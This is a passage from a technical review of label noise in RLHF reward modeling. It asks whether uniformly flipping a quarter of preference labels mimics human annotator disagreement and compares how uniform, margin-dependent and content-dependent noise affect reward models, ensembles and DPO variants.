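| Overrated responses | One model, n = 12,500 | One model, best n | Lowest of five scores | Gain at fixed n | Gain over tuned baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (clean) | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 (flipped) | 1.1 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

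With flipped labels, the single model does best at about n = 1,000 and has lost most of its gain by n = 12,500. The ensemble's measured advantage at n = 12,500 is 2.8 points, but 1.8 of those disappear if the developer draws fewer responses. On clean labels, tuning n hardly changes the comparison. In this example, flips still increase the gain over a tuned baseline, from 0.4 points to 1.0, but by much less than the comparison at fixed n suggests.

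Coste and colleagues' best-of-n comparison resembles the fixed-n column because they kept n at 12,500 for every method and both sets of labels. They also trained each reward model for five passes over the training pairs, which gave it several chances to memorize the wrong labels. Stopping earlier might have helped the single models, as it did for Ranjan and colleagues' image classifiers.

Their PPO comparison was fairer because they tuned the KL penalty for each method. The conservative ensembles' win rates still rose when labels were flipped, so a poorly chosen penalty is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But every run lasted 3,000 steps, and the team did not test whether stopping the single-model runs at their peak would have closed the gap.

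Aouad and colleagues tuned n separately for each reward model, and their results suggest a tuned baseline loses relatively little. If flipping a quarter of the labels is like discarding three-quarters of the pairs, then doing so to 46,000 pairs is like cutting them to 11,500. On their fitted curve, that cut lowers the peak gold score by about a fifth of the amount it rises between 600 and 300,000 pairs. Their theory gives the same upper limit on the achievable gold score for clean labels and for labels drawn from Bradley-Terry probabilities. However, they did not test uniform flips, and their curve fitted the noisy labels slightly less well.

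Comparing a method only with a tuned baseline can understate its value. A developer without gold scores may draw too many responses, and a method that loses less quality when that happens is more useful than its advantage over a perfectly tuned model suggests. Reporting the gain both at a fixed n and at each method's best n would show how much comes from better ranking and how much from robustness to over-optimization.

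## Is human disagreement like random flipping?

Human disagreement is only partly like random flipping. Errors from haste or closely matched answers tend to cancel out when several people label the same pair, as random flips would. But people also disagree because they want different things from an answer, and they can agree on the worse answer when they all rely on the same shortcut. The usual 25% flip rate is also somewhat high. It fits one group of crowdworkers, but the trained labelers for other datasets agreed with one another too often for a quarter of their labels to be uniform random flips.

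### Where the 25% comes from

Coste and colleagues based the rate on inter-annotator agreement, how often two people prefer the same response in a pair. They cited three earlier projects to put typical agreement at 60% to 75%, and mislabeled a quarter of their pairs to simulate the disagreement. However, the three projects measured agreement differently.

Stiennon and colleagues had labelers choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time when they did the task themselves. Ouyang and colleagues later found similar rates on a wider range of tasks, 72.6% among the labelers who produced their training data and 77.3% among a separate group. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the screening test for the training labelers favored candidates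 who agreed with the researchers, so unscreened workers may agree with each other less than 72.6% of the time.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported agreement of about 60% between authors picking the best of four texts. Two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% of the time with two, so 60% agreement is a much better result with four options than it would be with two.

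The third source is *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), the simulator that supplied Coste and colleagues' prompts and gold model. Its 66% figure is how often one crowdworker agreed with the majority vote of three others. Two individual workers would probably have agreed less often, because a majority vote is more reliable than one person's choice.

AlpacaFarm itself flips 25% of its training labels, but it does so to reproduce an effect seen with human labels. Dubois and colleagues simulated annotators by prompting language models in 13 ways. When reward models learned from these simulated labels, best-of-n sampling kept improving as n grew, whereas with human labels the results eventually got worse, which is called overoptimization. The team tried flipping 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the simulated labels and kept 25% because it was the lowest of these rates that produced overoptimization.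 The choice was not based on a finding that a quarter of human labels were wrong.

By one of the paper's own measures, the flips made simulated annotators disagree more than humans do. A human annotator differed from the majority vote of three others 35% of the time. For simulated annotators, the rate was 26% without flips and 43% with them.

### From agreement to a flip rate

A disagreement rate of 25% does not mean that each person is wrong 25% of the time, since either of the two could be the one who erred. Suppose two people independently pick the worse response with probability ε. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε). If A is their rate of agreement, then

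ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2.

Agreement of 75% between two annotators implies an error rate of about 15%, and agreement of 60% implies about 28%. A 25% flip rate simulates two annotators who agree on 62.5% of pairs. The 35% rate that Coste and colleagues used as a harder test simulates agreement of 54.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The formula assumes that people are equally likely to err on every pair. At the opposite extreme, half the pairs could be toss-ups on which everyone picks at random, and nobody errs on the other half. Two people would again agree 75% of the time, but each would now be wrong on 25% of pairs. If errors are independent and no more than half of the annotators err on any pair, 75% agreement is compatible with any average error rate from 15% to 25%. A flip rate equal to the disagreement rate is therefore correct only if all the errors fall on toss-ups, and in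 that case the simulation shouldn't flip every pair with the same probability.

The table applies both extremes to the published figures.

| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Error rate if equal on all pairs | Error rate if all errors are on toss-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labelers, Reddit summaries | 72% | 17% | 28% |
| Two InstructGPT training labelers | 72.6% | 16% | 27% |
| Two InstructGPT labelers from the separate group | 77.3% | 13% | 23% |
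| Two researchers picking the best of four texts | 60% | 16% | 27% |
| One AlpacaFarm crowdworker and a majority of three | 66% | 26% | 34% |

The error rates in the fourth row are for choices between two texts. They assume that people who cannot tell which text is best pick one at random, whether they have four options or two.

 

If errors are equally likely on every pair, four of the five rows imply error rates of 13% to 17%, well below the usual 25% flip rate. Only the AlpacaFarm crowdworkers come close to it. Flipping labels uniformly at rate ε multiplies the number of pairs needed by about 1/(1 − 2ε)², which equals 1/(2A − 1) when two annotators agree at rate A. The number of pairs needed therefore doubles when annotators agree 75% of the time, but quadruples at a 25% flip rate.

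Some workers did worse than those in any row of the table. Ziegler and colleagues hired labelers who agreed with them on the best of four texts only 46% of the time for Reddit summaries and 38% for a positive-sentiment task. On the same guessing assumption, these labelers would get about 30% and 37% of pairs wrong. If their errors were random, a 25% flip rate would be too low for them.

None of these conversions account for errors that annotators share. Suppose annotators agree 75% of the time, but on a tenth of the pairs something misleads most of them into preferring the worse response. Their agreement stays at 75%, but their error rate rises from 15% to about 22%.

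### Close calls and clear ones

Under margin-dependent noise, people err more often when the two responses are close in quality. The Bradley-Terry model has this property, but uniform flipping makes errors equally likely for every pair.

| Difference in reward | Labels reversed under Bradley-Terry | Labels reversed by uniform flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 25% |
| 1 | 27% | 25% |
| 3 | 5% | 25% |

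Uniform flips are harsher because they reverse more of the clear cases. On pairs three points apart, someone who followed the labels would lose an average of 0.75 points per pair under uniform flips and 0.14 under Bradley-Terry. On pairs 0.2 points apart, the losses would be 0.05 and 0.09, so neither kind of noise does much harm there.

Human agreement depends on difficulty. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries sampled from the same reinforcement-learned model, and about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with one written by a person. These agreement rates convert to error rates of 23% and 11%. The range is narrower than in the Bradley-Terry column, perhaps because each group of comparisons contained both close and clear pairs.

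Close pairs are common in preference data because both responses often come from the same model. Ziegler and colleagues warned that such pairs have no clear right answer, and that even people who understand the task the same way disagree about them. In AlpacaFarm, crowdworkers marked about 18% of their choices as only slight preferences, despite instructions to use that option as little as possible. Dubois and colleagues treated these choices like any others in training.

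Margin-dependent noise is relatively benign because more than half of the annotators should prefer the better response even on the closest pair. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, proposed a loss for learning rewards in simulated driving and control tasks. They proved that, in an idealized limit, noisy labels lead to the same best reward model as clean ones if the error rate is below 50% on every pair. Systematic errors can break this condition. If most people pick the worse response on a certain kind of pair, collecting more labels won't correct the error.

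### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

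These percentages alone do not rule out random flips. If four people each err independently on 15% of pairs, they will disagree on about 48% of them. The strength of the disagreements is more informative. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other, and close calls are unlikely to explain such strong disagreement.

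To find the causes, the team developed ten categories from 100 disagreements in each dataset, then had three authors classify 50 more from each. The table shows the share of disagreements that involved each main cause, and one disagreement can have several.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
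| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row is the closest to ordinary annotation error, because people may overlook a false statement or disagree about how much it matters. In most of the other rows, annotators can reasonably prefer either response. For example, when the prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response describes the database in the first person and another prints a command prompt.

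A weakness of explaining disagreements after the fact is that most pairs of responses differ in length or formatting, so a researcher can find a plausible cause even when an annotator simply clicked the wrong button. Applying the same categories to pairs on which all annotators agreed would show how much the listed causes explain. The authors also agreed only moderately with each other when classifying the disagreements, with a chance-corrected agreement of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect.

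A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained reward models to predict both the average preference for a response and how much people's preferences vary. They then measured how well the models could separate strongly disputed pairs from agreed ones by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.50. If disputes came from uniform flips, the text could not predict them and every method would score near 0.50. The new models scored 0.62 on MultiPref, and the best one scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Disagreement can therefore be partly predicted from the responses, although most of it remained hard to predict.

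Closeness in quality does not seem to explain the disputes either. Ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models predicted about as large a difference between the two responses on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. Using a small predicted difference to identify disputed pairs scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

Hidden context is researchers' term for anything that affects a person's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as who the person is. Suppose 60% of annotators like detailed answers and 40% like short ones. If the reward model is not given the annotators' identities, 40% of the labels will look reversed on pairs that differ in length, and none will on the rest. The average could be close to 25%, but the "errors" would all concern one feature and come from the same people every time. Every member of an ensemble trained on these labels would learn the majority's taste. For this reason, Siththaranjan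 and colleagues proposed predicting a distribution of rewards in 2023. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this method detected disputes better than chance but was much less accurate at predicting which response people preferred.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement in language tasks, also separates systematic variation from random variation. A model can learn only from the systematic part. The survey traces disagreement to the data, the task design and the annotators, and notes that these interact. For instance, people from different backgrounds may read an ambiguous sentence differently.

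The preferences annotators report also depend on how developers ask for them. Bansal and colleagues found that preferences inferred from ratings differ significantly from those inferred from rankings, according to the survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback. HelpSteer2's preferences come from ratings, so some of its labels might have been different if annotators had compared the responses directly.

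### Shortcuts that people share

The clearest example of a shared shortcut comes from Ziegler and colleagues' summarization models. After training on 60,000 human labels, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers still preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, by majority vote of three labelers.

Labelers who each flipped 25% of their labels uniformly at random could not produce a 96% win rate. A majority of three such labelers would be wrong 16% of the time, so even a perfect system could win only about 84% of comparisons. To reach 96%, each labeler must err on no more than about 12% of these pairs, by whatever standard they were using. Yet when the same workforce picked the best of four texts, they disagreed with the authors' choice more than half the time. The labelers were consistent, but they were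 apparently using a different standard from the one the authors wanted.

Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked for copying because it was a quick way to check accuracy. This was defensible, since the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and the copied summaries were more accurate. Ziegler and colleagues found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. Whether the labels were wrong depends on whether they are judged by the instructions or by what the researchers intended.

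Length raises the same difficulty. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers preferred the longer response 62% of the time and the one with a list 69% of the time. Longer answers may often be better, so these figures do not measure error. But any part of the preference that is unrelated to quality repeats across thousands of pairs, so a reward model can learn it. Random flips would only move these percentages towards 50%.

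Simulations can include errors of this kind. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, simulates annotators who each have their own bias towards certain wrong labels. In another version, every item has one tempting wrong label, which annotators choose half the time when they err. A preference between two responses has only one wrong answer, so bias can affect only which pairs people get wrong and how often.

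### What reward models memorize from human labels

A reward model can fit randomly flipped labels only by memorizing them. If human errors were uniform flips, the memorized pairs should therefore look much like a random sample of the data. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* reports results that do not match this prediction.

The team drew 25 random subsets from each of two datasets of human preferences and trained a reward model with about a billion parameters on each subset. Each preference pair was in 20 of its dataset's 25 subsets. To calculate a pair's memorization score, the team took the average probability that the human's choice received from the 20 models trained on the pair and subtracted the average from the other five. A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.40 would score 0.55.

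One dataset, PRISM, has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 people, with responses from 21 language models. The other, Community, has about 137,000 pairs from 770 people, and the responses in each comparison come from the same model. The team described every response with 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether it complied with the request, and added details about the users and conversations. A small neural network that predicted memorization from these features explained 39% of its variation in PRISM and 33% in Community.

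The strength of people's preferences was a major predictor in both datasets. After training on pairs with a wide preference margin, reward models became much more confident about those pairs but hardly better at recognizing such pairs they had not seen. In PRISM, the training loss used the margin, which may explain part of the effect. The pattern also appeared in Community, where the margin was calculated from other users' judgments and not given to the reward models.

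The reward models also memorized details of how the datasets were built. In PRISM, they associated the styles of certain language models with quality, so they had to memorize the cases where people preferred a usually unpopular model. In Community, they were especially inaccurate at predicting the choices of people with no more than a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. The team found no difference in these people's English or in the topics they discussed, so the reward models may have been memorizing something specific to that round.

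On unseen pairs, the reward models relied heavily on simple rules, such as favoring longer responses and ones that complied with the request. They had to memorize the exceptions. In PRISM, the most memorized pairs tended to be ones where the person preferred a brief answer, sometimes a single word.

If a reward model favors length, a person's choice of a one-word answer looks like a flipped label, even when that answer was exactly right. These apparent flips occur on pairs where people prefer the shorter answer, rather than at random. Reward models trained on the same data would probably all learn to favor length, so an ensemble of them would too.

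About two-thirds of the variation in memorization remains unexplained, and random human error could account for much of it. Some of it is measurement noise, since each pair had only five held-out results. The features are associated with memorization, but the study did not test whether they cause it. A smaller run with a larger reward model led to the same conclusions.

### Counting wrong labels with a reward model

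*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) appears to count wrong labels directly in two datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which contains helpful and harmless responses, and Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons. For each dataset, the team trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed every label that didn't match the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summary data. The team used the resulting labels as the ground truth for its other experiments.

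The 25% matches the usual flip rate but does not confirm it. The procedure reverses every label that conflicts with the reward model, so every final label matches the reward model's ranking. A conflict can mean that the person was wrong, the reward model was wrong, or the person had an unusual but reasonable preference.

Suppose that 14% of the human labels are wrong and that the reward model independently misjudges 15% of pairs. The two will conflict on about 25% of pairs, and the human label will be correct in roughly half of those conflicts. Reversing every conflicting label would leave 15% of the labels wrong, slightly more than at the start. The number of conflicts can also understate the number of wrong labels, because the reward model may have memorized some of the wrong labels it trained on, and its predictions will match those labels.

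Xu and colleagues checked whether the reversals helped. They trained language models with DPO on the original and the altered labels and compared both with a model that had not been trained on preferences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers to 4,000 test prompts. On HH-RLHF, the win rate rose from 51.0% with the original labels to 55.7% with the altered ones, too large a rise to be sampling error. On summaries, it rose from 59.4% to 60.2%, which could easily be chance.

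The HH-RLHF result suggests that many of the reversals were improvements, at least in Claude's judgment. But the altered labels were also more consistent, because they all came from one reward model, and consistent labels are easier to learn from even when some are wrong. People would have to relabel a random sample of the reversed pairs to separate these explanations.

### The case for random flips

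Some human error is probably close to random. An annotator who stops paying attention and clicks anywhere is wrong half the time, whatever the responses contain. If a fraction f of all labels come from such clicks, the result is uniform random flipping at a rate of f/2. AlpacaFarm replaces half of its simulated labels with coin tosses, which flips 25% of them. Inattention alone would produce that rate only if people ignored the task half the time.

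Dubois and colleagues found one worker who may have come close to this. The worker agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, and the team stopped using them and discarded their labels. The team had also hired only 16 of 34 candidates after a qualification test. Checks like these remove the most careless people, so inattention likely affects well below half of the remaining labels.

Stiennon and colleagues' data give more support to the random-flip model. On pairs with enough labels, one labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority vote of three labelers did so 77% of the time. If labelers and researchers all erred independently and at the same rate on every pair, the majority's agreement should have been about 78%, close to the observed value. If all the errors were on pairs where either choice was equally likely, it would have stayed at 72%.

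This comparison suggests that much of the disagreement behaves like independent noise when labelers are trained and the task is well defined. It cannot distinguish carelessness from personal taste, because a vote averages out both, and it cannot detect errors that labelers and researchers share. Stiennon and colleagues also found that excluding workers with poor agreement did not improve the reward model. This would be expected if those workers were careless rather than consistently mistaken, because noisy labels still carry some information.

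When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. One may have noticed something the other had missed, in which case the original disagreement was an oversight. Or one may have persuaded the other to adopt a different standard.

Human data alone cannot show which it was, because no preference dataset comes with the true labels. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) describes the same problem in image annotation, where checking a measure of agreement requires true labels that nobody has. The paper criticizes simulations that assume uniform noise and instead bases its simulated errors on datasets in which several people labeled the same images. Experimenters could do something similar for preferences with MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which both now include each annotator's choices. They could estimate how disagreement varies with length, formatting and closeness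 in quality, then flip gold labels at matching rates. This would still miss errors that nearly everyone makes, because those produce almost no disagreement.

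## Does the kind of injected noise change the result?

The kind of noise changes how much a given number of wrong labels damages a reward model. In one experiment, reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs changed about twice as many of the model's preferences as reversing a random 30%. It is less certain that the kind of noise changes how much ensembles, weight averaging or regularizers help, because most experiments that vary the noise test other methods or none.

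### The case for adding flips

Dubois and colleagues make the best case for injecting noise, because they checked their simulation against people. They collected preferences on 10,000 instructions from crowdworkers, from their pool of simulated annotators with a quarter of the labels flipped, and from a single GPT-4 prompt that gave much the same answer every time. They trained a reward model on each set and optimized against it with PPO, best-of-n sampling and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a language model on the responses that best-of-n selects.

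Win rates rose and then fell as optimization continued when the labels came from people or from the noisy pool, but they never fell with the GPT-4 labels. With the GPT-4 labels, best-of-n with 1,024 responses also looked much better than PPO, but with human labels it did worse, winning 50.7% of comparisons against a fixed reference model while PPO won 55.1%.

The flips mattered more than the variety of annotators. In a separate best-of-n test, the pool alone did not produce a decline, even though two of its members were told to prefer long or short answers. Adding flips to the single GPT-4 prompt seemed to be enough to produce one, and adding them to the pool produced the strongest decline. The amount of disagreement doesn't obviously explain this. A perfectly consistent annotator whose labels flip 25% of the time would disagree with a majority of three such labels about 33% of the time,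 not far above the pool's 26% without flips.

Gao and colleagues found overoptimization with noiseless labels, so label flips are not necessary for it. In the GPT-4 runs, the same prompt labeled the training pairs and judged the results, so the reward model was trained to match a single consistent judge. The results might still have declined with more optimization.

The noisy simulation ranked training methods in nearly the same order as human labels and human judges did, but it was less accurate about the size of their gains. The table shows each method's change in win rate, in percentage points, from the model they all started with.

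| Method | Noisy simulated labels, simulated judges | Human labels, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best-of-n, 1,024 responses | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Expert iteration | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | −0.1 | −6.4 |

Each underlying win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so no single discrepancy is conclusive. But a simulation can rank methods correctly and still be several points off on how much each one helps.

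The injected noise also made human judges like the resulting language model less. They preferred the PPO model trained on noisy simulated labels to the reference model 43% of the time, compared with 50% for the model trained on GPT-4's labels and 55% for the model trained on human labels. The starting model scored 44%. Human labels therefore did much less harm than the noisy simulated ones, though both led to a decline under further optimization. Differences in taste between the simulated annotators and the human judges could explain part of the gap.

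### Accuracy falls more slowly than margins

Random label flips have only a weak effect on a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, which is the usual check on the model. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance was unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong.

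Their figures at 30% noise are less reassuring, with accuracy between 78.9% and 95.4% of its peak, depending on the dataset and model. Guessing already gives 50% accuracy, so these percentages understate the loss. A reward model whose accuracy peaked at 70% would lose about a sixth of its advantage over guessing if it fell to 95.4% of that peak (67% accuracy), and about three-quarters if it fell to 78.9% (55% accuracy).

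Meanwhile, calibration improved. A reward model is well calibrated if the responses it gives a 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences based on language models' ratings, the average calibration error fell from 0.183 without flips to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped, because the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. The reward model did not necessarily become more useful, since a model that gave every response a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell better responses from worse ones.

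In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu measured how quickly randomly swapping preference labels shrinks the reward margin, the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. He swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. He then trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion, with several random seeds each. The average margin on test pairs halved at about 16% swapped labels for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma.

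This is roughly the compression to expect under the Bradley-Terry model, where flipping 25% of labels halves a small reward difference and flipping about 20% halves a difference of 2. A smaller margin is not necessarily harmful, because if every score shrinks by the same factor, best-of-n sampling still picks the same response.

But with 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa's preferences changed on about 11.3% of test pairs, although its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6.1% of the pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably also have occurred if Wu had retrained on clean labels with another seed. An ensemble can average out changes that differ from run to run, so swapped labels may give it more to correct than the small drop in accuracy suggests.

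Wu then tested the reward models with best-of-n sampling. For each of 200 prompts, he drew 64 responses, chose among them with each reward model, and graded the choices with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. The improvement from best-of-n shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and it disappeared at 50%, yet every reward model's own scores kept rising with n. Random flips therefore weaken the single-model baseline here too. Wu did not test whether an ensemble or a regularizer would restore the lost improvement.

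### Reversing close pairs and clear pairs

Wu also reversed 30% of the labels by targeting either the pairs with the largest reward margins or those with the smallest. The table shows how many of DeBERTa's preferences on test pairs changed in each case.

| Training labels reversed | Test preferences that changed |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, the clearest pairs | 23% |
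| 30%, the closest pairs | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

Reversing the closest pairs was almost as destructive as replacing every label with a random one. Gemma showed the same pattern. Reversing the closest pairs nearly eliminated its margins, while reversing the clearest pairs left them largely intact.

Mistakes on close pairs do relatively little harm only if most labels on those pairs are correct. Wu reversed every label in the selected group, so the labels on close pairs consistently favored the worse response.

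It is harder to explain why reversing the clearest pairs did so little damage, because those labels were just as consistently wrong and the responses in each pair differed more. Wu suggests that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs, but the experiment did not test this directly.

Wu's concern about close pairs comes from research on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has switched their choice. He asked 50 online participants to compare 20 pairs of AI responses each. For four of the pairs, he then showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. Participants failed to object in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected. This suggests that many of these preferences are weak, and that changing how a platform asks for them might change the answers. The experiment does not estimate how many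 preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after participants had chosen.

Wu also reports agreement rates, which are more useful for choosing a flip rate. His participants agreed with HH-RLHF's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and he cites 63% agreement between the dataset's researchers and its annotators. If both parties to each comparison have the same error rate, and that rate is the same for every pair, these figures imply error rates of about 33% and 25%. A 25% flip rate is therefore reasonable for imitating HH-RLHF, though too high for imitating the better-screened labelers in other projects.

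An experimenter should not necessarily flip another 25% of HH-RLHF's labels, because the flips add to any errors already there. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong and the errors are random, flipping 30% brings the total to 40%. Shen and colleagues also suspected that HH-RLHF contains more noise than the other datasets, because the predictions of models trained on it moved towards 50% faster as they added flips. Noise added to human labels is hard to compare with noise added to a gold model's labels, because the experimenter knows the total only for the gold model's labels.

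### Errors in the strength of a preference

Some datasets record how much better one response is than the other, so an error can change the size of the preference without changing which response is preferred. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proposed a reward model for such ratings that learns thresholds on the reward difference, so that a small difference corresponds to "slightly better" and a large one to "significantly better". They trained it on HelpSteer2, whose ratings run from −3 to +3, and added two kinds of noise.

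The first, which they call systematic shift noise, moves a rating one level up or down with equal probability. The second replaces a rating with a random draw from all seven levels. The table shows average RewardBench accuracy, in percent, with noise applied to different shares of the ratings. Without added noise, accuracy was 84.3%.

| Ratings affected | Shift by one level | Random rating |
|---|---|---|
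| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

Shifting every rating did no measurable harm, while randomizing every rating destroyed nearly all the information. However, the two columns contain very different numbers of reversed preferences. A one-level shift can turn "slightly better" into a tie, but it can't make the worse response the preferred one. A random rating reverses a preference three times in seven, so randomizing half the ratings reverses about 21% of the preferences. The comparison shows that reward models tolerate errors in the strength of a preference much better than errors in its direction, but it provides little evidence about how different patterns of direction errors affect them.

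The upward and downward steps in the shift noise are also random, so they largely cancel, whereas systematic errors follow a feature of the response. A better test of systematic error would use an annotator who always added a level for a longer answer.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained only their own method on noisy ratings, so their results don't show whether either kind of noise changes its advantage over other methods. In the shift column, accuracy rose by 3.8 points for no clear reason when the share of shifted ratings went from 75% to 100%, so the 3.9-point drop from randomizing a quarter of the ratings may not be meaningful either.

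Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, came closer to measuring an advantage under two kinds of noise. Their method, DPO-PoP, uses an extra label indicating which of two preferences is stronger. It trains the model to separate the responses in the stronger preference by at least as much as those in the weaker one. They tested DPO-PoP on UltraFeedback with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using a larger reward model to compare its answers with those of ordinary DPO.

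The injected noise affected only the extra labels, which ordinary DPO does not use, so the baseline stayed the same and the win rate directly measures the method's advantage. With uniform flips at 10%, 30% and 50%, that advantage shrank as the flip rate rose. Injected noise therefore does not always inflate a new method's measured advantage, and whether it does depends on whether the noise also affects the baseline.

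With margin-dependent flips, the advantage changed little as the noise increased. The team kept each correct label with probability

σ(difference in strength / τ),

so a higher temperature τ means more flips, particularly when two preferences are about equally strong. As τ rose from 1 to 16, the version of DPO-PoP that compares randomly chosen preferences won 56% to 59% of comparisons. It had won 62.4% in the main experiment without added noise.

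The kind of noise seems to matter, but the two tests may also differ in the amount of noise. The team did not report the flip rate at each temperature. By the formula, a pair with a difference in strength of 4 keeps its correct label 98% of the time at τ = 1 but only 56% at τ = 16. Unless the differences were much larger than that, the labels at τ = 16 were close to random, and it is odd that the method did best there. Some of its remaining advantage may not depend on the extra labels being correct.

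In the same paper, DPO-PoP's lead over a simpler method, which takes its margins from the dataset's scores, grew from about 1 percentage point to 11 with a smaller dataset. With all of UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 pairs, DPO-PoP won 62.4% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, and the simpler method won 61.3%. With only 7,500 pairs, the figures were 71% and 60%. But DPO-PoP takes twice as many training steps in this setting. Chittepu and colleagues showed that doubling the simpler method's steps did not help it on the full dataset. Extra steps could matter more with 7,500 pairs, where the simpler method may not have finished learning.

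### Flips that follow the content

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argued that the chance of an annotation error should depend on what the annotator is reading. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability ε for each pair from features such as the responses' lengths. If p is the probability that the language model being trained gives to the labeled preference, the loss is

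−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

This reduces the influence of doubtful labels. Suppose the language model gives a labeled preference only a 10% chance of being right. Ordinary DPO strongly corrects the model towards the label. With ε = 0.25, FA-DPO applies a sixth of that correction. If ε is above 0.5, FA-DPO trains the model towards the opposite preference, in effect undoing the flip.

To test the method, the team chose which labels to flip with a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. They flipped every label whose predicted flip probability passed a threshold, and adjusted the model to get the flip rate they wanted. The table shows FA-DPO's lead over the best competing method, in percentage points, for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The competing methods include label smoothing and Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss, both of which assume the same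 flip rate for every pair.

| Flip rate | UltraFeedback, accuracy | UltraFeedback, win rate | HH_Golden, accuracy | HH_Golden, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.30 | −0.15 | +0.37 | +0.35 |
| 10% | +1.30 | +0.65 | +2.50 | +6.10 |
| 20% | +8.07 | +0.85 | +10.27 | +20.55 |
| 30% | +14.10 | +3.25 | +25.29 | +29.60 |
| 40% | +16.70 | +2.55 | +36.83 | +24.50 |

FA-DPO has almost no advantage in win rate without injected flips, but a very large one on HH_Golden, a variant of Anthropic's preference data, when flips are common. Its lead also grows with the flip rate on larger models. On UltraFeedback, the lead rose from 0.6 points at a 20% flip rate to 12.4 at 40% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 6.6 to 14.0 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

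The flips suit FA-DPO unusually well because a logistic model generated them and FA-DPO fits a logistic model to find them. The team made the task harder by restricting FA-DPO to the length features, but its predictions still clearly separated flipped from unflipped pairs. On HH_Golden, its accuracy was 98.8% with 40% of labels flipped and 99.6% with none flipped, so it undid nearly all the damage. If the flips had been uniform, no feature could have identified them, and FA-DPO should have estimated nearly the same flip rate for every pair. Much of its lead over methods that assume a single rate would probably disappear. Xu and colleagues did not report a run with uniform flips to check this.

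The first row for UltraFeedback, which has no added flips, differs from the others in more than noise. The team used all 61,100 training pairs for that row, but for the others they removed pairs with nearly equal scores before adding flips, which left 42,400. FA-DPO also had all its features available only in the runs without flips. The growth between 10% and 40% is therefore stronger evidence than any comparison with 0%.

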